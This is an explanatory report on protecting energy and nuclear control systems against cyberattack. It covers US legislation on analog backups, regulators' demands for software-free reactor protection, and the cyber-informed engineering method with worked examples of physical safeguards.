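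The bill took three and a half years to become law. The first version got a hearing in July 2016 but did not advance. The senators reintroduced it in January 2017, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 28 December 2018, but that Congress ended days later and they had to reintroduce it in January 2019. Congress then included it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019, according to LegiScan's *US HB680*. According to a statement from the office of Senator Jim Risch (2019), another sponsor, the programme would use engineering concepts to remove vulnerabilities that hackers could exploit.

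According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the laboratories were to work with owners of the most critical energy systems and makers of key components to identify new classes of vulnerability, and to evaluate technology and standards that isolate and defend control systems. Utility Dive reported that the solutions to be tested included "analog and nondigital control systems". The law also required the Energy Secretary to form a working group to develop a national engineering strategy.

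Congress did not require utilities to install anything. The version that the Senate committee approved in July 2019 made participation voluntary, exempted information that companies shared from disclosure laws, and gave no federal agency new power to issue rules. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and reports, but a later act would have to provide the money. The laboratories' final report was due two years after the first payment. The strategy had the more lasting influence, through the Energy Department's cyber-informed engineering programme, which selects physical protections according to the consequences they prevent.

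Some witnesses doubted the need for the bill more than the value of analog equipment. Duane Highley, who ran an Arkansas electricity cooperative, told the 2016 hearing that worst-case scenarios "rarely reflect the true threat environment", according to *Highley Talks Electric Grid Protection with Senate Panel* (2016), a report by NRECA, the cooperatives' trade association. The Energy Department supported the bill's goals in 2017 but said many companies already did such assessments, partly because mandatory security standards required them.

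The practical objections to analog backups concern cost, parts and the loss of remote control. Hand-operated and electromechanical equipment needs people who know how to maintain it, and fewer technicians learn this each year. Spare parts for old relays can be hard to find, but digital equipment can also need spares after an attack. The Ukrainian companies could not restore remote control without replacing the ruined converters, and E-ISAC and SANS advise utilities to consider how many spares they need.

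Losing remote control is the most serious of these objections, and the Ukrainian figures allow a rough estimate of its effect on outages. With 225,000 customers and 57 substations, each substation served about 3,900 customers on average. If a dispatcher can restore supply remotely in five minutes after an ordinary fault, while a crew needs 65, losing remote control adds about 3,900 customer-hours of outage per fault. A six-hour blackout caused by an attack amounts to about 23,400 customer-hours, six times as much. For a substation with one such fault a year, giving up remote control reduces total outage time only if the substation would otherwise suffer an attack like the one in 2015 more than once every six years.

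Few substations face that risk, so replacing remote control with manual control would usually leave customers worse off. The estimate changes if the attack can destroy a transformer that takes a year to replace. A year without supply for 3,900 customers is about 34 million customer-hours, as much as about 8,800 ordinary faults, although a utility would normally reroute power long before then. The case for breakers that ignore remote commands is stronger at the few substations where such damage is possible.

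Most utilities can keep remote control and add a manual backup. A local/remote selector switch on the breaker cabinet can physically disconnect the remote command wires while a crew is working or an attack is under way. The switch must interrupt the circuit itself, because a switch whose position the substation controller only reads has the same weakness as the key on the Triconex safety controllers.

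## Nuclear plants: backup controls and displays that use no software

The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act does not require US utilities to keep analog backups. Nuclear operators have less choice because a regulator must approve a reactor's safety systems before the reactor can run. For more than thirty years, regulators have asked what would happen if one software fault disabled every channel of a computerised protection system at once. In Britain, this question led to an extra protection system that uses no software. US policy calls for separate displays and controls in the control room but does not require them to be hardwired.

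A reactor's protection system does much the same job as the safety controllers at the Saudi refinery. If a pressure, temperature or other measurement passes its limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. This is called a reactor trip. The system can also start emergency cooling. Designers often install four channels in separate rooms, and the reactor trips when two of them detect a measurement past its limit.

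### One cause, every channel

Relays and pumps in separate channels usually break at different times, but identical programs that receive the same readings do the same thing at the same time. If a programmer has mishandled an unusual combination of high pressure and low water level, the error does no harm until an accident produces that combination, and then it affects all four channels at once.

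Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, lists programming, software design and hardware design errors among the possible causes of these failures. Dorman, then the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was less concerned about analog systems, which have no software and combine fewer functions. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gave more specific examples in *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022). A processor can lock up without warning, and a program can contain unintended functions or fail to finish all its safety calculations within its time cycle.

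Engineers often estimate the effect with a simple model. Let p be the chance that one channel fails when the plant needs it, and β (beta) the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If either of two channels can do the job alone, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives

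0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011.

If two independent channels each fail with a probability of 0.01, both fail with a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001. If one in ten of each channel's failures has a cause shared by both channels, the pair is about 11 times as likely to fail. The table compares this pair with other arrangements.

| Arrangement (p = 0.01 for each channel) | Separate failures | Shared cause | Total |
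|---|---|---|---|
| Two truly independent channels | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Two similar channels, β = 0.1 | 0.00008 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Four similar channels, two must agree, β = 0.1 | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Two channels of different design, β = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Going from two similar channels to four barely changes the total, while a second channel of a different design cuts it to about a fifth. The values of β are illustrative, and realistic ones are hard to choose. Dorman wrote that there was still too little experience to be confident in any figure for how often software causes such failures. In an attack like the one on the refinery, both β and p rise to nearly 1.

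According to the IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018), plants often add a separate backup system where a common-cause failure during an accident could have unacceptable consequences.

### The EPR and its two computer platforms

The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor developed by the French company AREVA, relied heavily on computers for both control and protection. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Finnish regulator STUK was the first to question this part of the design, in December 2008, followed by the British regulator and France's ASN during 2009. On 2 November 2009 the three regulators published a common position, the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009).

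The three regulators reasoned that if a safety system protects the plant against a failure of the control system, the two should not fail together. The EPR did not meet this principle because the two systems had "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity". AREVA and the companies planning to run the reactors agreed to change the design. The regulators accepted that the changes might differ between countries, for instance in how a plant backed up its safety systems, as long as they were equally safe. AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and described the exchange as a normal part of approving a new design.

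Britain's objections to the EPR are the best documented, in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013). The reactor's main protection system ran on Teleperm XS and its second line of protection on SPPA-T2000, two computer platforms originally developed by the same company. Less important systems could also write data into the main protection system, whereas British practice normally lets data flow only outwards from a safety system. Neither the control room nor the remote shutdown station had displays or manual controls built to the highest safety class.

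The regulator also rejected the reliability figures. AREVA and the French utility EDF, which had jointly submitted the design, claimed that the main platform would fail only once in 100,000 demands and the second once in 10,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation thought these figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit reliability claims for such systems to one failure in 10,000 demands.

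The tests later agreed for the main system show why. They include 48,000 statistical tests, which simulate demands chosen at random. If the system really failed once in 10,000 demands, its chance of passing them all would be

(1 − 0.0001)^48,000 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. A clean run would therefore be good evidence that the system does better than one in 10,000. To show one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 480,000 tests, and even those would prove nothing about accidents that the testers had not thought to simulate.

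EDF and AREVA's own study found that with more credible reliability figures, the plant's estimated risk would approach or exceed the British regulator's basic safety levels, so lowering their claims alone would not have been enough. In response to the formal issue the regulator raised in April 2009, they lowered both claims and added a third system that does not use computers.

| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
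|---|---|---|
| Main protection platform | 100,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
| Second computer platform | 10,000 demands | 100 demands |
| Non-computerised safety system | not in the design | 1,000 demands |
| All of them, if truly independent | 1 billion demands | 1 billion demands |

The last row is the product of the figures above it. The third system makes up exactly for the thousandfold cut in the other two claims, but only if nothing can disable all three together. If a shared cause disabled all three once in a million demands, the total would be a thousand times worse. The regulator therefore asked the companies to justify the figures both individually and in combination.

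### What the non-computerised system measures and does

The new system must bring the reactor to a stable, safe state after a total loss of its computers and keep it there until staff can restore them. The *PCSR* (2012), EDF and AREVA's pre-construction safety report, describes how the system works. Each of four separate divisions receives signals from sensors that measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, and from neutron detectors outside the core, which indicate the reactor's power. The divisions exchange their results over dedicated wires, and two of the four must agree before the system acts.

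It then opens the breakers that release the control rods, trips the turbine and starts some emergency systems. Operators can also start equipment by hand from a panel of conventional switches and indicators, and their commands reach the electrical switchgear without passing through a computer.

The system uses no software to make its decisions, but it is not wholly analog. Its platform, called UNICORN, combines digital and analog components in dynamic logic. In such circuits a healthy channel typically carries a constantly changing signal, so a signal that stops changing reveals a stuck component. EDF and AREVA also describe a clock signal that exposes failures during normal operation. This addresses the main weakness of relays, their hidden faults. Computers handle the backup's alarms and data logging, but its information reaches the operators' normal screens over a one-way link.

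Inside the system, a lost signal counts as a vote to act, but the designers made the final outputs to the breakers and switchgear require power to act, unlike the refinery's controllers, which trip the plant by cutting the current. Requiring power makes an unnecessary shutdown less likely, but a division that has lost power cannot open its breaker or start its pump. EDF and AREVA gave each division two electrical supplies, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation told the future operator to assess the effects of a loss of power.

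### How independent is the backup?

The non-computerised system shares no software with the systems it backs up, but its signals pass through conditioning equipment that also serves the computers. If that equipment distorts a pressure signal, the computers and the backup may both receive the wrong value. EDF and AREVA proposed using a mix of designs for the conditioning modules and for the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. The regulator accepted the plan but left the detailed proof for later.

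The computers and their backup also both depended on ventilation. Electronic cabinets of every kind overheat without cooling, so a single ventilation failure could disable both. The companies' studies of ventilation and electrical supplies led to significant changes in both, and to additional control systems for the redesigned ventilation.

The regulator found other links between the systems in the documents. In an early outline, operators needed the computerised screens to see the backup's status. When questioned, EDF and AREVA confirmed that the hardwired panel would show it as well. A drawing in a later submission still routed the backup's outputs through an interface of the SPPA-T2000 platform, and the regulator told the future operator to resolve the discrepancy. The two computer platforms also shared hardware and software components. The companies committed to replacing firmware in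 one and a communications chip in the other, and to avoiding a third shared part.

The backup still has one link to the second computer platform, which sends it a "life signal". This signal lights an indicator in the control room and helps operators decide when to switch to the hardwired panel. It stops if the computers crash, but it may continue if an intruder only falsifies the values on the screens. Operators would then have to notice that the screens disagree with the conventional indicators. The automatic trips would still depend on the backup's own logic.

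The British regulator closed its original issue in November 2010, once EDF and AREVA had committed to the changes, but asked for proof of the new system's design. The companies sent 24 documents, and the regulator raised 13 sets of questions. By March 2013 it was satisfied with the case, although the modules were still under development and had no final reliability figures. The future operator must also show that the backup, once triggered, keeps acting until a person resets it. No EPR has yet started up in Britain, so the backup's failure rate of one in 1,000 demands remains a design target.

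### Finland's hardwired backup

Finland faced the same problem, but its EPR, Olkiluoto 3, was already under construction when the regulator, STUK, raised its first questions. That made the questions more awkward than in Britain. Like the British design, Olkiluoto 3 has a hardwired backup for its computerised protection. In 2014 STUK approved the overall architecture of the plant's controls, but World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture* reports that the regulator wanted more evidence that the backup was independent of the digital systems. According to NS Energy, the owner, TVO, complained at the time that installation was not moving because the technical design was incomplete. Both regulators accepted a backup without software in principle, then spent years asking what it shared with the computers.

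Finnish researchers are still working on how to calculate the benefit. In *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture*, Tyrväinen and Björkman (2024) modelled a simplified boiling water reactor with a main protection system, a second of a different design and a hardwired backup. Their model also covers the equipment that determines which system's command takes priority. If every command to a valve passes through the same priority device, a fault in that device can stop all three systems from operating the valve.

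### The US rule on control-room displays and controls

The United States asks for less hardware. In 1993 the NRC staff proposed a four-part policy for computerised safety systems. Under the first three parts, an applicant had to assess its design for common-cause failures and test each possible failure against the accidents in its safety report. If a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed another means of performing that function or a substitute for it. This could be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality, as long as the same cause was unlikely to disable it too.

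In the fourth part, staff wanted operators in the main control room to have displays and manual controls that were safety-grade, hardwired, independent of the safety computers and different from them in design. The commissioners, who have the final say, struck out "safety-grade" and treated the demand for hardwiring as general guidance to apply case by case.

In 2022 Dorman asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to show that they could safely do without an automatic backup. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the same flexibility for the displays and manual controls. The staff refused because, without those displays and controls, a common-cause failure would leave operators unable to perform the most critical functions by hand. Those functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant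 in the reactor, isolating the containment building and keeping it intact.

On 25 May 2023, the commissioners approved a revised policy that went further than their staff had proposed. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new text, which still requires independent displays and controls but lets an applicant propose "a different approach" if the plant has a commensurate level of safety. Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, also confirmed that the displays and controls still do not have to be hardwired. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had supported the use of risk calculations, but it also called manual backups that do not depend on software an important design principle.

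### Davis-Besse, 2003: a safety display lost for hours

In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that attacked Microsoft database servers, entered the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio over a data line that bypassed the firewall. Two of the plant's computers failed together because they shared a network. Operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System for nearly five hours, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), a reposted news report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2003) reports that traffic from the worm also made the plant process computer unavailable for several hours.

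The worm did not affect the safety display's analog backup. CBS News reported that operators normally used the two computer systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counted as safety equipment. The worm did not falsify any readings, so the operators knew the display was down.

The incident was a mild test because the reactor had been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel lid of its vessel. After eleven months, the fuel was giving off well under a thousandth of the heat it produces at full power. The backup stayed available, but nobody had to use it to manage an accident.

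### Is a second system worth having?

Computerised protection has advantages, including the self-testing described earlier, and Dorman credits it with greater reliability and safety benefits. A strict rule on backups can slow its adoption. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, describe software common-cause failure as a remaining obstacle to replacing the analog equipment in existing plants. An owner who expects a digital replacement to need a second system as backup may keep the ageing analog equipment instead.

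A backup also adds equipment that can go wrong. The British regulator first criticised the EPR's controls for being too complex, and part of the remedy was yet another system, with four divisions of cabinets and its own tests, spare parts and training. This made sense partly because EDF and AREVA also agreed to remove most of the connections leading into the main protection system. False trips are a smaller worry if the designers use voting. With the rates assumed for the refinery (one false trip per channel in ten years and a three-day repair), four channels of which two must agree would trip the plant falsely about once in 1,000 years, because

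12 × 0.1² × 3/365 ≈ 0.001 per year.

Whether a backup is worth the expense depends largely on how often the plant needs the function. Suppose a reactor needs to trip once a year and needs emergency cooling for a large pipe break once in 10,000 years. If the computers fail together once in 10,000 demands, a needed trip fails once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 million years. But if an applicant can justify only one failure in 100 demands, the trip fails once in 100 years and the cooling once in a million. The case for a backup is then very strong for the trip and much weaker for the cooling. A backup that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce failed trips to one in 100,000 years.

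Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reported in a separate assessment that EDF and AREVA added a trip signal to show that the EPR had a second, different way of detecting frequent faults. The signal responds to high pressure in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water away from the reactor. A trip on a different measurement can still work if the first sensor, or the program that interprets it, is wrong.

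Manual controls are cheaper than a second automatic system, but they only help if operators have time to use them. US policy accepts manual action as a backup only if operators can complete it within an acceptable time. A slow loss of cooling may leave them half an hour, while a large pipe break may leave them minutes or less. Operators also need accurate readings to know which control to use, so the policy requires displays as well as controls.

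The NRC's four points concern failures and do not mention attackers. A backup digital display can satisfy them if it comes from a different manufacturer than the main display, since the same programming error is unlikely to affect both. But an intruder may be able to alter both if they are connected to networks. A hardwired indicator avoids this problem, provided its signal does not first pass through a reprogrammable device.

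## Cyber-informed engineering: choosing physical protections by consequence

Reactor owners discuss with a regulator which functions need a backup, but most other owners decide alone which of several hundred valves, pumps and breakers should have a protection that software cannot override. Cyber-informed engineering (CIE), which Idaho National Laboratory developed with funding from the US Department of Energy, is a way of making that choice. Engineers start from the worst physical damage a cyberattack could do, then change the design so that an intruder with full control of the computers still cannot cause it.

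### From the Aurora test to a national strategy

In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breaker. They opened the breaker, let the generator drift out of step with the grid, and reclosed the breaker. Each closure made the machine jump. The rubber coupling between the engine and the generator broke up first, then the engine's crankshaft, and some parts landed 80 feet away. The test lasted about three minutes, mainly because the researchers stopped to assess the damage after each closure.

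The damage came from the timing. While a generator is connected, the voltages on both sides of its breaker rise and fall together. Once the breaker opens, they drift apart by an angle δ (delta), which can reach 180 degrees, where one voltage peaks as the other bottoms out. Closing the breaker then drives a surge of roughly

surge = 2 × sin(δ/2) × short-circuit current.

A generator that would feed four times its rated current into a short circuit carries 0.7 times its rated current if its breaker closes 10 degrees out of phase with the grid, and 6.9 times if it closes at 120 degrees. The surge twists the shaft violently. A generator running 1 Hz fast drifts through 360 degrees every second, so an attacker can close the breaker at 120 degrees by waiting a third of a second after the generator is in phase.

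Ten years later, Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering*, set out a framework of 11 elements for nuclear and radioactive material facilities. They argued that security products usually protect the outer boundary of a control system and leave the devices inside it as vulnerable as before. They wrote that engineers should identify the few functions that must work, then either protect the digital equipment behind them very strongly or design out its known vulnerabilities. Like the nuclear regulators, they warned against relying on spare equipment of the same kind.

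The law on analog backups that Congress passed after the Ukrainian blackout called for a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. The strategy's recommendations cover awareness, education, tools and guidance, existing infrastructure, and federally funded research into future energy systems (Wright and Sachs, *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, 2023). It has 12 principles, compared with 11 elements in the 2017 report.

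### The four steps of CCE

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a set of principles that engineers can apply to any system, preferably during design. Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a narrower procedure for working through the ways a saboteur could wreck a critical system that an organisation already runs. Idaho National Laboratory's training slides present CCE as the practical method for carrying out the national strategy. CCE is based on the assumption that if skilled and determined attackers target a network, it "can and will be penetrated" (Idaho National Laboratory, *Consequence driven Cyber Informed Engineering*, 2021).

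A power station with a generator like the one in the Aurora test can illustrate the four steps.

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team lists the events that would do the most harm and ranks them. Suppose it scores each event from 0 to 5 for danger to people, length of outage and cost of repair, and counts danger twice. A wrecked generator that takes a year to replace might score 16 out of 20, an overfilled fuel tank 12, and a week without control-room computers 4.
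2. **System-of-systems analysis.** For the generator, the team traces everything that can make the breaker close. This includes the closing coil, the relay that commands it, the relay's settings file, the laptop that loads the file, the contractor who owns the laptop, and any remote connection.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team takes the attacker's place and works out a complete plan. An attacker would need a way into the relay, its model and settings, and some way of knowing when the generator was running. The team also notes where each piece of information is stored, since a wiring diagram on an office server may be the easiest thing to steal.
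4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team looks for a point where a physical change would defeat the whole plan. Here it could install a synchronism-check relay, which compares the voltages on the two sides of the breaker and lets it close only when they nearly match.

The new relay needs its own voltage connections and a contact in series with the closing coil, so that no command can bypass it. If the check is only a function inside the digital relay that the intruder controls, the intruder can switch it off. An attacker might instead open and reclose a breaker at a substation outside the station, where the new relay would have no effect, so the map in step 2 has to extend beyond the owner's fence.

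Leaving likelihood out of the ranking in step 1 is the most contestable part of the method. Engineers have decades of records for the equipment failures in the refinery calculation given earlier, but nobody has a comparable rate for attacks by a foreign intelligence service. An attacker who learns that a station left its generator unprotected because an attack seemed unlikely may also choose it for that reason. However, a team that ignores likelihood can spend its money guarding against a spectacular event that no one would bother to cause. Step 3 partly corrects for this, because an attack that needs many separate pieces of access looks less plausible once the team has written them down.

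An owner can go through CCE with the laboratory's help and the department's sponsorship, hire a licensed partner, or use its own staff and the published reference material.

### The principles that bear on measurement

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) attaches a key question to each of the twelve principles: consequence-focused design, engineered controls, secure information architecture, design simplification, layered defences, active defence, interdependency evaluation, digital asset awareness, supply chain controls, planned resilience, control of engineering information, and organisational culture. About half of the principles affect the choice and placement of independent instruments.

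Consequence-focused design comes first because it determines which measurements matter. A plant may have 2,000 sensors, but perhaps only a dozen whose false readings could hide an impending explosion or the loss of a machine that takes a year to replace. Those are the ones to duplicate outside the control system. Secure information architecture then covers how independent the key measurements are of one another when somebody has to diagnose a fault, which could have helped Texas City's operators. Wright and Lampe suggest building in a way to verify data against the process itself, analog controls or past values. A flow balance is one such check, and it is safer than using past values from the historian.

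Design simplification means removing features the plant does not need. Products often arrive with more functions than the buyer asked for, and switching one off does not remove it. Where engineers cannot remove a feature, Wright and Lampe advise setting an alarm on its use or blocking the relevant commands at a network boundary. They also ask designers to consider what a simplification takes away. A transmitter with only an analog output has no remote settings for an intruder to change, but it cannot report its own faults to the maintenance office.

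Layered defences help only if the failure of one leaves the others working. A password on a furnace's workstation, a firewall and an encrypted link each help keep out an intruder, but none of them stops someone using a stolen laptop that already has access. A flame detector wired to the fuel valve shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, however the attacker got in.

Active defence is a plan for what staff will do when they suspect an attack, including who may start and end the response. A disagreement between an independent gauge and the digital display can trigger it. If a dial gauge is accurate to 0.25 bar and the display to 0.1 bar, the two can differ by up to 0.35 bar when nothing is wrong. A plan might tell the operator to report a difference of 0.5 bar and to switch the pump to local control at 1 bar. Without such thresholds, an operator working alone at night has to decide which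 instrument is wrong, and may well distrust the gauge because it is cheaper.

For planned resilience, Wright and Lampe ask how to turn "what ifs" into "even ifs". Under the 2017 version of this principle, engineers assumed that any digital device may be compromised at some time in its life, and asked how the plant would keep running in the meantime, perhaps at reduced output. Some CIE analyses include an exercise called a "day without automation". A crew that tries it learns which gauges it can read, which valves it can turn by hand, and how many people that takes, without having to find out during a blackout as the Ukrainian companies did.

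### Eliminate, substitute, engineer, and only then instruct

Safety engineers have long ranked protections by the hierarchy of controls, and Wright and Sachs apply it to cyberattacks. The best option is to make the harmful event impossible, which they concede can rarely be done. The next is to substitute something less dangerous, though this may bring new problems. The third is an engineered control such as a manual override, and they insist that it must not depend on a digital mechanism. Procedures rank fourth because they are cheap but less effective. Protective equipment, which shields people from an event without preventing it, ranks last.

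As an example, suppose an intruder could run a variable-speed pump until it bursts a pipe rated for 10 bar.

| Option | What the owner could do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Fit a pump that cannot exceed 9 bar at any speed | No spare pressure for peak demand |
| Substitute | Use a motor drive with fewer settings and no network port | A technician's infected laptop can still change it |
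| Engineered control | Fit a relief valve, or a pressure switch that cuts the motor's power | Needs testing and can act falsely |
| Procedure | Have an operator read a dial gauge every shift | The pipe may burst hours before the next reading |
| Protective equipment | Put a barrier around the pipe | The pipe still bursts |

Even a fully independent local gauge ranks low in this order because it protects the pipe only when somebody reads it and acts. The same measurement ranks one step higher when it drives a switch wired to the motor. Bochman's hardwired vibration sensors would count as an engineered control only if they stopped the machine, because if they just lit a lamp, protection would depend on a procedure.

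### A battery with its own thermostat

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) applies the method to a large battery that supplies a housing estate during power cuts. A sensor sends each battery module's temperature to the management computer as a 4 to 20 mA current. If the temperature exceeds a stored maximum, the computer sends a 12-volt signal to a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that disconnects the module.

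For each step, the analysts ask what an attacker could achieve by altering the data. Lowering the stored maximum below ordinary operating temperatures would disconnect healthy modules and leave the estate without backup power. Raising it would let a hot module stay connected, shortening its life and increasing the risk of thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself until it burns.

The analysts choose a thermostat on or near the module, set 5 to 10 degrees above the computer's limit. When it trips, it opens the contactor using power from inside the cabinet. In normal operation the computer acts first, so the thermostat never trips. The analysts write the thermostat into the battery's specification and require maintenance contractors to inspect its setting every season.

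The design is sound but has three gaps. The thermostat does not prevent the first attack, which disconnects healthy modules. It also opens the same contactor as the computer, so neither can break the circuit if the contacts weld shut. Finally, the maintenance instruction requires contractors to check that the thermostat suits the season and the limit currently set in the computer. If an intruder has raised that limit from 50 to 80 degrees, a contractor following the instruction may raise the thermostat to 90. The contractor should instead take the setting from the cell manufacturer's data sheet, and should warm the thermostat to check that the contactor opens.

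Lampe and colleagues also describe an owner who wanted the convenience of a networked microgrid, a small local power system that can run apart from the grid. The owner first decided that losing the microgrid was the worst acceptable result of an attack. The owner then kept the network connection but used hardwired relays instead of network-controlled ones, and added a disconnect that operators can reach to isolate the microgrid and run on utility power alone.

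### The engineered-controls database

Idaho National Laboratory released a collection of examples, its *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* report on engineered controls, in September 2025 so that each team would not have to invent such devices from scratch. Its dataset, the *Engineering Controls Database*, followed in January 2026. The official summaries of the two do not give the number of controls. Conklin's University of Houston poster, *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation*, sorts engineered controls into six families. The examples in the right-hand column below are ordinary devices that illustrate the families, not entries from the database.

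| Family | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Remove the avenue of attack | A mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening fully |
| Recognize | Show that something is wrong | A dial gauge, or a float switch wired to a bell |
| Resist | Limit the loss of performance | A relief valve, or a tank holding a day's supply |
| Redirect | Steer the process back or stop further harm | A relay that cuts power to a motor |
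| Restore | Shorten recovery | A hand crank on a breaker, or a spare controller on a shelf |
| Reconfigure | Change the system after an incident | A second switch where the first one proved inadequate |

A team can use these families to find gaps in its protections. A plant with only dial gauges can recognise an attack but cannot resist one. If it has a hardwired trip but no gauges, the machine stops and the staff have to guess why.

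The programme's publications differ on what counts as an engineered control. Conklin calls the methods non-digital, and Wright and Sachs rule out dependence on a digital mechanism. But the summaries of the database describe controls that act at "the physical and algorithmic levels", and Lampe and colleagues include logical modifications. An algorithmic control might be a line of code that limits how fast a valve opens. It prevents many accidents and some careless attacks, but an intruder who can rewrite the program can delete the line. At the Saudi refinery the intruders came close to gaining that power over the safety controllers. An owner using the database should therefore check whether each control would still work if the controller's program were compromised. The definition still seems unsettled, since it was one of the themes of Lampe's talk *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management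 for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (2026).

### A hydrogen plant beside a reactor

The fullest published example is *Cyber-Informed Engineering Case Study of an Integrated Hydrogen Generation Plant* (Eggers, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed a design for an unbuilt plant that would make hydrogen with heat and electricity from a nuclear power station. Some of the steam that normally drives the station's turbine would instead pass through a heat exchanger, condense, and return to the reactor's side. The heat exchanger would heat a separate loop of water, which would carry the heat to equipment that splits steam into hydrogen and oxygen.

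When the review started, the drawing showed pipes, pumps and heat exchangers but no valves or instruments. The design had no controls yet, so nobody had considered cyberattacks on them. A team with backgrounds in engineering, risk, cybersecurity and operations spent a week on the design, and began by adding valves and sensors. The important valves were the existing one that feeds the turbine and two new ones, one that diverts steam to the heat exchanger and one that controls flow through the exchanger.

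The team then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique the process industries have used since the 1960s. For each section of pipe, a HAZOP team combines quantities, such as flow or temperature, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. An ordinary HAZOP covers broken equipment and human error, but this team asked which wrong signals could produce each deviation, whether sent deliberately or by accident.

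| Deviation | Wrong valve movement | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More steam to the heat exchanger | Turbine valve closes | Pressure rises in the steam generators and the reactor trips |
| More steam to the heat exchanger | Diversion valve opens too far | Unplanned change in the reactor's power |
| More flow in the return line | Valve on the heat exchanger opens | Steam pressure falls, with an unplanned change in power |

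The first hazard already exists at any such power station, but the second comes from connecting the hydrogen plant. Drawing more steam cools the water that returns to the core. Colder water slows neutrons more effectively, which speeds up the chain reaction. In the original concept, a rise in the hydrogen plant's demand for heat could increase the steam drawn from the reactor. An intruder in the hydrogen plant's computers, which might have weaker security than the reactor's, could have used that link to disturb the reactor.

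The team recommended separating the two plants' controls completely, including their data connections, so that the hydrogen plant's demand cannot change the flow of steam. This is elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and it required only a change to a drawing. The team also simplified the control scheme, using pressure, temperature and flow sensors to set the valve positions. An extra heat exchanger and a split return line improved the plant's thermal efficiency but were unrelated to security.

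Separation removes one route to the diversion valve, but the valve can still open too far if its own controller fails or is compromised. A physical restriction in the steam line would limit the flow in that case. A large reactor sends roughly 1,700 kilograms of steam a second to its turbine at about 70 bar. At that pressure, no more than about 1 kilogram a second can pass through each square centimetre of an opening, however low the pressure on the other side. To cap the hydrogen plant's share at 5 per cent, or 85 kilograms a second, designers could therefore fit a restriction with an opening of about 85 square centimetres, roughly 10 centimetres across. The flow could not exceed that cap even with the valve fully open and every computer compromised. Designers would need a safety analysis to determine whether the reactor can tolerate a sudden 5 per cent diversion, and the cap would also limit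 the plant's hydrogen output.

Measurement was the least finished part of the proposed system, which had no redundant instruments. Eggers and colleagues left the choice between adding separate sensors and sharing the reactor's to a later design stage. They also suggested that the designers consider replacing digital devices with analog ones, or PLCs with programmable chips, if a later risk analysis called for it. The study did not cover the secure layout of the networks. Yet they list an operator failing to notice incorrect values on the main control board among the serious consequences for a reactor, and only an independent measurement would help with that.

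### Evidence that it works

The hydrogen study measured only its participants' opinions, and did so informally. They said that they had learned a great deal and that the design had improved. Both claims are believable, and the drawings show the improvement. But removing a control link from a drawing does not show how many incidents the plant would have had. Wright and Sachs also report, without giving results, that advanced reactor designers and water industry consultants have used the method. None of these accounts compares incidents at plants that adopted CIE with incidents at plants that did not.

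Comparing plants with and without CIE would be very hard because damaging attacks are rare. If CIE halved their number, a study would need about 46 damaging attacks in a group of plants without CIE and 23 in an equally large group with it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one plant in 100 without CIE suffered such an attack each year, each group would need 460 plants for ten years. Attackers would also not choose their targets at random, and owners who adopt CIE are probably more careful in other ways. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham et al., 2024), published in September 2024, two years after the national strategy, gives MITRE's recommendations on how to quantify the benefits.

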